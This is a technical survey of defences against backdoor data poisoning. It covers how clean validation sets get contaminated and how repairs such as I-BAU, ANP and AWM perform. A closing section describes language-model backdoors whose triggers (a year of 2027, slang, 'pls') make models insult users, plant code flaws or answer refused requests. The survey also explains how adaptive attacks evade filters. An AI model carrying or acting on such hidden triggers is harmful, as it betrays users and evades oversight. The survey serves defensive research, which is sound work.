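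Malicious clients can also lie in their reports. When the server didn't discard outliers, false reports cut accuracy on the attacked class from 83% to 16%. With the outlier check, two attacks designed to fool it had little effect. The more successful one lowered the detection rate for malicious updates from 100% to 90% in a backdoor test, but the attack success rate was still only 2.5%. However, FLShield assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, whereas FLTrust can work with a malicious majority if its clean data is good enough.

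In Kabir and colleagues' tests, nobody could reconstruct recognisable training pictures from the blends. But the server normally still receives each client's own update, which can also reveal private information. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's study, the server could work out from a single update which classes a client had drawn, although its reconstructions looked like typical sketches of those classes rather than the client's own. When it saw only the combined update of five or more clients, its estimate of how many sketches belonged to each class was less accurate than assuming that every class had the same number.

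Secure aggregation lets a server learn the combined update without seeing the individual ones. This protects the clients' privacy, but it also hides the individual updates that FLTrust and Zeno have to examine. Kabir and colleagues describe a version of FLShield that uses secure two-party computation to keep client data private from a curious server.

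## When poisoned examples enter the validation set

A defender with no independent source of clean data may have to pick her validation set from the data she suspects. If 1% of that data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 pictures has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned picture, and a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng and colleagues measured how much so few poisoned pictures weaken five defences. They also tested whether people could find the poisoned pictures. People missed too many, so the researchers wrote a program to select clean ones.

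### How little contamination it takes

The table gives their results in percent. The attack on the first four defences paired a simple patch with a wrong label. For Meta-Weight-Net, a fifth of the training labels were wrong.

| Defence | Measure | No defence, or guessing | Clean set | Contaminated set | Bad examples in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned pictures caught | 50 | 99.95 | 3.11 | 1 in 100 |
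| MNTD | AUC | 50 | 99.92 | 62.78 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR after repair | 97.4 | 18.83 | 62.67 | 30 in 1,000 |
| I-BAU | ASR after repair | 97.4 | 12.58 | 81.82 | 8 in 1,000 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Accuracy | 69.99 | 91.18 | 81.84 | 20 in 100 |

The frequency detector separates each picture into coarse and fine patterns and looks for the unusual traces that many triggers leave there. It learns what is normal from the clean pictures. MNTD uses the clean pictures to train 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones, then learns to tell the two kinds apart.

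Both defences probably fail because the trigger appears in examples that are assumed to be clean. If one of the detector's 100 "clean" pictures has a white square in the corner, the detector can learn that white squares are harmless and miss the poisoned pictures, which all have the same square. Similarly, ten poisoned pictures in MNTD's set could give its supposedly clean models the attacker's backdoor.

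Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both train the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger. Poisoned pictures in the validation set train it to do the opposite, since they pair the real trigger with the attacker's label. Zeng and colleagues say that I-BAU is affected more because it adds the reconstructed trigger to fewer pictures, so a few poisoned ones can more easily outweigh them.

According to the paper's summary, the defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% contamination, but the table shows this only for I-BAU. Contamination was exactly 1% for the frequency detector and MNTD, and 3% for Neural Cleanse. Meta-Weight-Net's validation set was as dirty as its training data, yet accuracy was 12 points higher than with no defence, so the method seems fairly robust.

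The frequency detector's collapse may also be an extreme case. In a later test, the researchers drew its 100 pictures at random from data that was 5% poisoned, so about five of them would have been poisoned. The detector caught 45% of pictures with the same kind of trigger, which is far better than 3% but still too low to be useful.

### Asking people to find the poison

A defender could check her validation set for poisoned examples by hand. Zeng and colleagues tested how well this works with 48 professional labellers from three companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 100 pictures poisoned by a different attack, and gave each set to three labellers. The labellers saw each picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

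| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8% |
| Picture and label | 10 | 11% |
| Picture only | 5 | over 86% |

They also rejected 9% of the clean pictures. When the attacker had changed only the picture, they flagged about 14% of the poisoned pictures, which is only slightly better than picking at random.

Suppose a defender draws 1,000 pictures from data that is 1% poisoned and has people check them. About one of the ten poisoned pictures will pass the check if their labels are wrong, but eight or nine will pass if they come from a clean-label attack. About that many poisoned pictures ruined I-BAU's repair, though in that test their labels were wrong.

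The researchers acknowledge that people might notice more in larger pictures than in CIFAR-10's, which are only 32 pixels wide. Three people per attack is also a small sample. But the gap between 11% and 86% is too large for either limitation to explain easily, and stealthy attacks are designed to fool people.

### Why outlier detectors choose the wrong pictures

The researchers also tried five existing methods of scoring how unusual each example is, keeping the least unusual ones in each class. None produced a clean set against all twelve attacks they tested on CIFAR-10, and some did far worse than a random draw.

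One method keeps the examples with the highest loss early in training, on the assumption that networks learn poisoned examples quickly. This makes some sense against backdoors, but examples with wrong labels are the hardest for a network to fit. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, about 90% of the examples the method chose had wrong labels. Ren and colleagues noted the same problem with weighting examples by loss.

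Another method reconstructs a typical picture of each class from the trained model and keeps the pictures closest to that reconstruction. Against one clean-label backdoor, every picture the method chose from the target class was poisoned. Presumably the model had learned to treat the trigger as the most typical feature of that class.

### Splitting the data against itself

META-SIFT relies on a different observation. A model trained only on clean data does badly on poisoned data, because the labels are wrong or the pictures differ from those it has seen. The program therefore looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If D is the whole dataset and B the part used for training, it looks for the B that maximises

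Σ L(θ_B, z) over the examples z in D but not in B,

where θ_B contains the parameters that minimise the loss on B.

For example, suppose ten pictures have the label "truck". Six show trucks and four show cats with a white square. A model trained on the six trucks might have a loss of 3 on each cat, or 12 in total. If one of the cats replaces a truck in the training data, the model partly learns to associate the square with the label. Its loss might then be 1 on each of the three remaining cats and 0.2 on the held-out truck, or 3.2 in total. The search chooses the first split, which separates the trucks from the cats, because its total loss is higher.

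However, training on the four cats and testing on the six trucks might give a total loss of 18, which is higher still. The loss alone does not show which part is clean. META-SIFT avoids this problem by requiring the training part to contain at least half of the data, because it assumes that most of the data is clean.

Trying every split would be impossible, so the program gives each example a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 instead of putting it wholly in one part. It then maximises

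Σᵢ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ_v, zᵢ), where θ_v minimises Σᵢ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ).

As in Meta-Weight-Net, a small network computes each weight from the example's loss, so the program doesn't have to adjust 50,000 weights separately. But Meta-Weight-Net needs clean examples to judge the weights, whereas META-SIFT uses the low-weight part of the suspect data. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
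2. Make a second pass. For each batch, take a trial step, adjust the weighting network to increase the loss on the low-weight examples, then take the real step with the new weights.
3. Repeat this with different random choices to get five models, each with its own weighting network.
4. Give each of the five a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every picture, and average the weights they assign.
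5. Keep the pictures with the highest average weight in each class.

The program doesn't directly enforce the rule about half the data. It starts with all the examples in the training part and stops early, so most of them stay there.

### How clean the selected set is

META-SIFT selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of them poisoned, in every run against all twelve attacks. It did the same against eleven attacks on traffic sign images and nine on face images, and the researchers report similar success on parts of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it took about 500 seconds on a graphics processor. Three of the five older methods first need a fully trained model, which took 5,411 seconds to train, and the slowest method took seven hours in total.

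The selected pictures also worked well as a validation set. The table gives results in percent for the patch attack.

| Defence | Measure | Known clean set | Random sample | META-SIFT's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned pictures caught | 89.3 | 44.9 | 88.5 |
| MNTD | AUC | 99.2 | 47.3 | 99.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR after repair | 18.8 | 62.7 | 16.4 |
| I-BAU | ASR after repair | 12.6 | 96.6 | 10.7 |

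Both repairs worked slightly better with the pictures META-SIFT selected than with pictures known to be clean. Zeng and colleagues suggest that META-SIFT favours pictures that a model still recognises after cropping and blurring, which may help the repair reconstruct the trigger more accurately.

The selection stays clean only up to a certain size. Against a patch attack on CIFAR-10, the researchers could select about 5,200 pictures before including a poisoned one. With one model instead of five, the limit was about 1,600, and without the random cropping and blurring it was 280. They estimate that about 5% of a dataset can be selected safely across attacks. This is enough for most defences that need a validation set, but too little to train a good model from scratch.

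### When most of a class is poisoned

META-SIFT still selected a clean set when 40% of the target class was poisoned. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the pictures it chose from the affected classes were poisoned.

The program selects pictures class by class, so an attacker needs to poison a majority in only one class. This is a good deal easier than Zeng and colleagues' CLIP example suggests. They consider it impractical for an attacker to poison a majority, and note that for CLIP this would mean controlling 200 million image-text pairs. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 pictures of trucks, an attacker who labels 5,000 other pictures "truck" has poisoned half of that class but only 10% of the dataset, the rate in most of Zhao and Wressnegger's HARVEY tests. In CIFAR-100, which has 500 pictures per class, 500 relabelled pictures would be enough, or 1% of the dataset.

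The researchers also tried two adaptive attacks that keep the poisoned pictures in the minority. One adds noise to each poisoned picture so that a clean model classifies it as labelled. The other adds noise that raises the weight META-SIFT's own trained models assign to the picture. Both kinds of noise worked as intended, and under the second attack those models selected only poisoned pictures for the target class. But the defender trains new models on the altered data, and these again selected 1,000 clean pictures.

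This is only limited reassurance, because the noise often spoiled the attack it was meant to hide. Under both methods, the success rate of a clean-label backdoor fell from 100% to below 10%, leaving little to defend against. The patch attack is better evidence, since it still worked on about 90% of pictures and META-SIFT excluded its poisoned examples. In both attacks, however, the noise was designed against fixed models and did not account for the retraining. The researchers leave open whether an attacker could design noise that does.

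### Using CLIP as a second opinion

A defender can also get help from a model that somebody else has trained. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use a public version of CLIP, which can sort pictures into classes it was never specifically trained on by comparing them with the class names. Their method (CGD) gives each training picture x with label y two scores:

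- −log p_CLIP(y | x), which is high when CLIP thinks the label is wrong.
- −log p_model(y | x), from a model trained on the suspect data for five rounds, which is very low when that model is unusually sure of the label.

If an image of a cat with a white square is labelled "truck", CLIP might give that label a probability of 1%, for a score of 4.6. An image of a real truck might get 90%, for a score of 0.1. A clean-label attack adds the square to images of real trucks, so CLIP gives them about the same scores as clean images of trucks. But the model trained on the suspect data may have learned to rely on the square and give their label a probability of 99.9%, for a score of 0.001.

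CGD treats a picture as clean if its CLIP score is outside the top fifth and its model score is outside the bottom fifth. It treats a picture as triggered if its CLIP score is in the top tenth or its model score is in the bottom tenth. It then trains the model further to keep the labels of the clean pictures and, for the triggered pictures, to forget the labels and move towards CLIP's outputs.

On CIFAR-10 with eleven attacks, this defence cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%, while the best of eight other defences left it at 20.3%. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Splitting the data and repairing the model took under three minutes, not counting the 17 minutes to train the original model.

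Because the cut-offs are ranks, CGD marks at least a tenth of any dataset as triggered, even if the dataset is clean. If more than a fifth of the labels were wrong, the CLIP score alone could not remove them all. Most of the tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, well within these limits.

Xu and colleagues also used the part of the data that CGD selected as clean, usually about 70%, as the validation set for older defences. With this set, I-BAU reduced the ASR of attacks whose trigger varies between pictures to 6%, compared with 30% when it used a known clean set. For attacks with a fixed trigger, the ASR was higher with CGD's selection, at 26% compared with 17%. The known clean set contained only 5% of the data, and a much larger set may make up for some contamination, so these results don't show how clean CGD's selection was.

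### How far CLIP can be trusted

CGD needs no clean examples, but it assumes that CLIP can recognise the classes and has no harmful backdoor of its own. Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions.

The researchers ran three attacks on each of 17 datasets. The clearest failure was on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP classified only 13.4% correctly, barely better than guessing among ten digits. One attack still had an ASR of 100% after the repair. The ASR of the other two fell below 9% because the second score doesn't depend on CLIP. In another test, the researchers added noise to CLIP's predictions until only 7.5% were correct, and CGD still kept the ASR at 5% or less. But that dataset has 200 classes, so 7.5% is 15 times the accuracy of guessing. The defence depends on how much better than guessing CLIP does on the task, and a defender with medical scans or factory parts can't assume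 that it will do much better.

To test the other assumption, they gave CLIP a backdoor, in one case with the same trigger and target class as the attack on the training data. CGD still removed the original backdoor from the model and did not transfer CLIP's backdoor to it. However, all these tests used a simple patch, which the second score can detect without CLIP. A harder test would combine a backdoored CLIP with an attack that only the CLIP score can detect, such as one that changes the labels but not the images.

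An attacker would need to poison CLIP as well as the defender's data, which is a real obstacle. But the defender now has to trust the training data for this version of CLIP, two billion image-text pairs that nobody could check by hand, instead of a few hundred pictures that she could at least look at.

A theorem also limits how often the split goes wrong, but only if the two scores mostly separate clean pictures from poisoned ones, which is the point in doubt. The theorem also requires that the scoring model did not train on the pictures it scores, a condition that Xu and colleagues state their own implementation doesn't meet.

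In *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation*, Yu (2025) uses backdoored models and a benign one to split the data, then gives the poisoned part a new label. The final model learns to put triggered inputs in this "trap" class instead of the attacker's target class. This defence also depends on having a benign model to start from.

### Splitting without a clean seed

Some splitting methods start from a small clean "seed". *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (ASD), for example, needs ten clean pictures per class. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, argue that privacy rules and scarce data can make even a seed that small unrealistic. Their method needs no seed and splits the data in two ways. One split is based on what each example means to the model, and uses techniques for recognising inputs that belong to none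 of the known classes. The other is based on how hard each example is to learn. The method also uses the attacker's target label, which they say is easier to find than clean examples.

They report beating existing defences by more than 20% in average defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in accuracy + 1)/2,

where a rise in either counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. If the gain is in percentage points and accuracy is the same, 20 points of DER correspond to an ASR about 40 points lower. This is a large improvement, though an average can hide attacks that still get through.

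Averaged results had hidden such attacks before. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) retested several defences that need no clean data, including their own HARVEY, against stealthier attacks with 5% of the data poisoned. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over five runs. ABCS is their new method.

| Attack | HARVEY, no clean data | ASD, 100 clean pictures | ABCS, no clean data |
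|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern (Blended) | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 1.8 | 17.3 | 0.9 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 39.6 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Partly hidden pattern (Adaptive Blend) | 75.4 | 34.8 | 5.7 |

HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% in its original tests, but it failed badly against the last attack, in which each training picture contains only part of the trigger. ASD's 100 clean pictures helped against this attack but were not enough.

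ABCS keeps the examples that the network remains unsure about. After ten rounds of ordinary training, it measures the entropy of the network's prediction for every training picture in each of the next 40 rounds, rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, and averages them:

score(x) = (1/40) Σₜ rescaled Hₜ(x),

where Hₜ(x) is the entropy in round t. Poisoned pictures, which networks usually learn early, get low scores. In each round, the method also trains the network to be less confident about the pictures it is already unsure of, which widens the gap. Finally, it trains a new network on the highest-scoring pictures.

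On CIFAR-10, the defence kept about 55% of the data, and accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without it. The whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training because the final training set was smaller.

ABCS relies on the assumptions that poisoned pictures are less common than clean ones and that the network reaches high confidence on the poisoned ones sooner. The results for Adaptive Blend suggest that an attacker can make the second assumption less reliable, since 0.54% of the pictures ABCS kept (about 150 of 28,000) were poisoned, compared with none for the simple patch. A network trained from scratch on the kept pictures had an ASR of only 5.7%, but 0.8% contamination was enough to ruin I-BAU's repair. Data that is clean enough to train on may therefore still be too contaminated to serve as a validation set for another defence.

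### Clean but not typical

META-SIFT needs a clean majority in every class, CGD needs a pretrained model that can do the task, and the seed-free methods need the attack to leave some mark on how the network learns. Which is safest depends on the defender's situation. Someone sorting everyday photographs from thousands of unrelated suppliers can reasonably rely on CLIP or on a clean majority, but someone who buys all the pictures of one rare class from a single supplier can't assume that most pictures in that class are clean.

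Even a clean selection differs from a random sample of clean data. META-SIFT seems to favour pictures that are easy to recognise, and ABCS deliberately keeps those for which the network's predictions are uncertain. This may do no harm when the selection is used to repair a model, and Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that it can even help. But it could distort an alarm threshold. A threshold set using only easy pictures may cause too many false alarms on clean but difficult ones, while one set using only difficult pictures may be lenient enough to let triggered inputs through.

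## When the validation set is too small or comes from elsewhere

A validation set with no poisoned pictures can still be unsuitable for repairing a model if it is too small or its pictures differ from the training data. Researchers usually test repairs with clean pictures from the same dataset as the training data. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) also tested repairs with pictures from outside that dataset.

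### Five sources of clean pictures

The researchers set aside 5% of each dataset's training pictures and trained backdoored models on the rest, normally with 10% of the data poisoned. They used seven attacks and seven repairs. Four of the repairs were plain fine-tuning, ANP, FT-SAM and FST. The others were NPD, which adds a small layer that filters the network's features, SAU, which trains the model against reconstructed triggers, and NAD, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher.

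Each repair had the same number of clean pictures, which was 2,500 for CIFAR-10. This "auxiliary dataset" came from one of five sources:

- **Seen:** clean pictures from the model's own training data. The researchers knew which pictures were poisoned, so this is the best that a filter such as META-SIFT could achieve.
- **Reserved:** the 5% that they had set aside.
- **Brightness-shifted:** pictures with altered brightness, to imitate photographs taken in different light.
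- **Synthetic:** pictures from an image generator.
- **External:** ImageNet photographs, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10's. The researchers used these only for CIFAR-10.

Every repair method gave the highest accuracy when it used images the model had already seen. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of a model with a simple patch backdoor after repair with each of the other four image sources. The last column shows the effect of the researchers' own remedy, Guided Input Calibration (GIC).

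| Repair | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External | External, with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPD | 87.9 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| ANP | 89.0 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 82.7 | 86.5 |
| SAU | 86.8 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 79.9 | 84.0 |
| FST | 86.5 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 77.6 | 84.4 |
| FT-SAM | 90.2 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 88.2 | 86.2 | 76.4 | 85.1 |

The attack success rate (ASR) was below 4% in all these tests, so with this easy backdoor the source of the pictures affected only accuracy.

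Wei and colleagues conclude that ANP and NPD are slightly less sensitive to the source of the pictures because they change the model less, while fine-tuning methods adjust many weights to fit the pictures they are given. The results with external photographs support this, as NPD lost 3.5 points and ANP 6.3, compared with 6.9 to 12.3 for the others. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Changing the brightness harmed ANP's results more than those of any fine-tuning method, and SAU did better with synthetic pictures than with reserved ones.

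### Forgetting the backdoor and the task together

Training on familiar pictures can fail to remove harder backdoors, because the gradients are too small to change the weights much. If the model gives a truck from its training data a 99.9% probability of being a truck, the gradient at that output is −0.001. If it gives a truck from another source only 60%, the gradient is −0.4, which is 400 times as large. Larger gradients move the model further from its backdoored parameters, but they also undo more of what it learned about ordinary pictures.

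Wei and colleagues found that unseen pictures helped most where seen ones did badly, and they offer a similar explanation. Their example is plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack. In Wei, Liu and Zha's earlier tests of distance-driven repair, fine-tuning on clean pictures equal to 5% of the training set reduced that attack's success rate only from 99.9% to 96.1%.

Unseen pictures don't always help, though. Where seen pictures already worked well, switching to unseen ones sometimes lowered the ASR further and sometimes raised it. The benefit also depends on the repair method. Against the Blended attack, FT-SAM with external photographs left an ASR of 10.1% and an accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 11.6% and 92.7% in the earlier tests. The models were not identical, but using external photographs seems to have lowered accuracy by about 12 points while barely reducing the ASR.

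### Guided Input Calibration

GIC adjusts the clean pictures to suit the model before the repair begins. It needs no examples from the original training data, because it uses the backdoored model as a guide. That model classifies ordinary pictures well, so a picture that it labels correctly and confidently probably resembles its training data. The method looks for the transformation g that minimises

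Σ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), with g(xᵢ) no further than δ from xᵢ,

where f is the backdoored model and the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the available pictures and their labels. In the experiments, g simply added a separate pattern to each picture. The program adjusted each pattern over 100 steps and could change no pixel value by more than 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning lost 12.3 points when it used external photographs, and GIC recovered 8.6 of them. Some of the largest gains came on other datasets with synthetic pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent after repair with FT-SAM.

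| Attack | Traffic signs | Traffic signs, with GIC | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet, with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90.1 | 96.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 |
| Blended | 88.4 | 92.0 | 18.6 | 43.1 |
| Input-aware | 93.4 | 96.0 | 22.0 | 45.0 |

The ASR was below 2% throughout, but for the models that were only 15% accurate, this is weak evidence that the repair worked, since random guessing among 200 classes would choose the target class only 0.5% of the time. With GIC, the repaired models still misclassified more than half of ordinary pictures, although they would have made some of those mistakes before the repair.

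If a backdoored model guides the adjustment, it might add the trigger to pictures labelled "truck", the target class, because the trigger easily makes the model more confident in that label. The repair would then train on triggered pictures with the attacker's label. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change to prevent this and report that the adjusted pictures don't look poisoned. A faint trigger might fit within the limit, but in the FT-SAM test with external photographs, GIC raised the Blended attack's success rate only from 10.1% to 10.5%.

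Their theorem doesn't settle the matter. For a model with two classes, it considers an adjusted picture and a training picture to which the model gives the same probability p, and shows that the squared distance between their features is at most

4M² − (4/‖W‖²)(log((1 − p)/p))²,

where M is the greatest possible length of the features and W contains the last layer's weights. If M is 1 and W has length 5, the limit on the distance is about 1.8 when p is 0.9, barely below the maximum of 2, and about 0.8 when p is 0.99. Confident predictions therefore do bring the features together. But the training picture could be a poisoned one, so the theorem can't rule out that GIC moves pictures towards the trigger.

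GIC also removes some of the unfamiliarity that helps a model forget its backdoor. The attack success rate rose in about half of the patch tests, by at most one point. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

### Generated pictures and borrowed datasets

Synthetic pictures worked better in Wei, Liu and Zha's tests. Their repair used 2,500 generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and accuracy was at most half a percentage point lower than with real ones. The ASR was 1.1% for the patch attack and 0.2% or less for Blended and WaNet. This is encouraging for a defender who has a good generator, but a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 so well has to be trained on CIFAR-10 or very similar data, and the defender has to trust that data.

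Data from elsewhere can also make a defence worse at finding the trigger. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes a defence that cleans each input before it reaches the model. One stage removes the ordinary content of a picture to expose the trigger, so it depends on examples of ordinary content. Training the defence on CIFAR-100 to protect a CIFAR-10 model lowered average accuracy over 11 attacks by 5.3% and raised the ASR by 1.1%. The ASR rose most for attacks that spread a pattern over the whole picture, such as Blended.

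### What happens at 1%

*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) compared repairs on CIFAR-10 using clean sets equal to 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. With 5%, FT-SAM reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 97.9% to 2.1%. With 1%, or 500 images, the success rate stayed at about 80%, possibly because one pass over 500 images has a fifth as many training steps as one over 2,500, so the parameters change less.

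ANP also failed at 1% against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, with an ASR of about 80%. Wu and Wang's original tests of ANP succeeded with 500 pictures, but they didn't include Narcissus. With 5%, Narcissus still had an ASR of 54% after ANP, and another clean-label attack had an ASR of 81% after FT-SAM. With 10%, the worst ASR for most repairs was below 40%, but a rate close to 40% would still be unsafe.

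In other cases, repairing a model with a small validation set removes the backdoor but makes the model less accurate. The repair in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. But on traffic signs, accuracy was 70.2% with the smallest set and 94.2% with a larger one. One percent of that dataset is about 390 pictures for 43 classes, or about nine per class. Wei, Liu and Zha's repair also kept the ASR low at 1% but lost accuracy.

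### Down to one picture per class

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, reduced the clean set to ten pictures, one for each class of CIFAR-10. Like I-BAU, their method (AWM) looks for a change to clean pictures that makes the model misclassify them. It then multiplies each weight in the network by a number between 0 and 1, chosen so that the change no longer causes errors. This can weaken a single connection, whereas ANP would delete the whole neuron.

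The table shows accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for a patch attack on a large network. Before repair, accuracy was 87.8% and ASR was 97.9%. The researchers count a defence as successful if ASR is below 15%.

| Clean pictures | I-BAU, accuracy | I-BAU, ASR | ANP, accuracy | ANP, ASR | AWM, accuracy | AWM, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.4 | 11.3 | 85.6 | 10.2 | 86.9 | 10.5 |
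| 500 | 84.9 | 35.6 | 83.4 | 11.2 | 83.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 11.4 | 83.6 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 81.1 | 11.2 | 80.5 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 60.4 | 32.8 | 76.5 | 9.0 |

With ten images, I-BAU reduced accuracy by 28 points and left the backdoor intact. ANP couldn't reliably find the backdoor's neurons because, with so few images, its perturbations no longer pushed the network towards the target class. AWM removed all five backdoors in this test but reduced accuracy by between 10 and 18 points, a loss the paper describes as minimal.

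I-BAU's failure with 100 pictures seems to contradict its own paper, which reports an ASR of 4% for one attack with a set of that size. The choice of network may explain much of the difference. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) report in *Trap and Replace* that the original I-BAU tests used a fairly small network and that the recommended settings worked poorly on their own network. Chai and Chen's results fit this account. With 200 pictures, I-BAU left the patch attack with an ASR of 84% on their large network but 15% on a small one. ANP had trouble on the small network instead, where its accuracy fell to 65%.

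### Where tiny sets seem to be enough

Several methods reported to succeed with very little clean data also rely on something besides that data. *Trap and Replace* requires the defender to control training. The network learns to reconstruct its input pictures as well as classify them, which keeps most of the backdoor in the last few layers. The defender then replaces those layers and trains the new ones on clean pictures. In a test with one attack, increasing the number of clean pictures from 250 to 2,500 raised accuracy from 72% to 84%, while the ASR stayed below 1% throughout. The clean pictures are needed mainly to teach the new layers the ordinary task.

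Huo and Wolter's method, which was the most reliable in their comparison at 1%, also controls training. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) reports success with less than 0.1% clean data, or under 50 pictures for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. That method widens the gap between the target class's score and the other classes' scores on clean pictures, so it presumably depends on identifying the target class.

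A defence can also learn a lot from the network's weights. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi, 2023) compared repairs using ten CIFAR-10 pictures. Its method prunes filters, the groups of weights that each detect one pattern, if their weights can strongly amplify a small change in the input and they behave unusually on the ten pictures. This reduced the average ASR over four attacks to 2.4%, with an accuracy of 89%. An older method that uses only the weights reached 6.5% and 87%. ANP left an average ASR of 50%, and AWM 39%. The ten pictures therefore improved the result a little, but most of the information came from the weights.

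Hashemifar and colleagues' defence also has a setting for how unusual a filter must be before the method prunes it. They recommend a value between 3 and 4, but at 4 the method pruned no filters in two of the four attacks.

Hashemifar and colleagues got much worse results for AWM than Chai and Chen did. With ten pictures, AWM left a patch attack with an ASR of 65%, compared with 9% in Chai and Chen's test. But ANP did better, with an ASR of 2% compared with Chai and Chen's 33%. Hashemifar and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data, while Chai and Chen poisoned 5%. A lower poisoning rate can make a backdoor harder to remove, but that would not explain why ANP did better. The two teams' models also differed in accuracy before repair (93% and 88%), and the choice of ten pictures may matter too.

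Even the strength of a trigger can change how well a defence works. Two papers report different results for FT-SAM against the Blended attack, and Wei (2025) attributes the difference to how strongly the trigger pattern was mixed into the images. A claim that a repair needs only ten or 500 images therefore applies to a particular attack, network and settings.

A defender with very few pictures would also struggle to notice the damage. With ten pictures, a single mistake changes measured accuracy by ten points, about as much as AWM's smallest loss. Having 2,500 external photographs doesn't fully solve this problem, because the repaired model might do well on photographs like those while making many more mistakes on the pictures it is used for.

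## Backdoors in language models

Nearly all the models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model instead generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Clean examples can still help a defender repair such a model or search it for a trigger, but both tasks are harder when the output can be any text.

### Open-ended outputs and triggers

Neural Cleanse searches an image classifier for a trigger once per class. A language model has no such short list to search, because a backdoor could make it insult the user, put security flaws into code or answer a dangerous question that it would normally refuse. There are also too many possible triggers to try. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² triggers of five tokens (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

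The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored language models for testing defences. Their triggers include the word "pls", a statement that the year is 2027, a request written in Gen-Z slang and any mention of a particular famous person. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), triggers include the user's location and network address, which the system adds to the prompt automatically.

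"Clean" is also harder to define for language models. A picture of a cat has one correct label, but a question can have many good answers, so the defender has to judge answers by their meaning. Hughes and colleagues used one model to judge whether an answer complied with a harmful request and another to judge whether it was hostile. These models can be wrong, and the defender has to know what they should check for.

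### Fine-tuning on clean reviews

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tried the simplest repair on a model that was still used much like a classifier. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an instruction-tuned model with 80 million parameters, to label film reviews as positive or negative. In a clean-label attack, they added "Tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive reviews (5% of them) and left the labels unchanged. The model then labelled as positive 99% of negative reviews that ended with the phrase.

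The defender in this study doesn't have the film reviews, but has 20,000 clean Yelp reviews of businesses (the paper's "defense dataset"). She fine-tunes the model on them for five passes. The table shows the results in percent. The last column gives the ASR for a model trained on the same film reviews without the poison.

| Test reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after 100,000 reviews | ASR, never poisoned |
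|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST2, the poisoned source) | 90.6 | 89.6 | 99.2 | 86.4 | 52.9 | 9.9 |
| Films (IMDB) | 86.7 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 92.7 | 96.3 | 85.0 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Products (Amazon) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 77.5 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 3.7 |

The repair nearly removed the backdoor for three kinds of review but left it mostly intact for film reviews, the kind the attacker had poisoned. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to the phrase together with other words common in those film reviews. If the Yelp reviews seldom contain these words, training on those reviews undoes only part of what the model learned.

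Using 20,000 Amazon reviews as the clean set reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on the original film reviews only to 72%. This is a bad result for the defender, since the model's users will probably give it text like the text it was trained on. The clean set was also large, with over 100 times as many reviews as the attacker poisoned.

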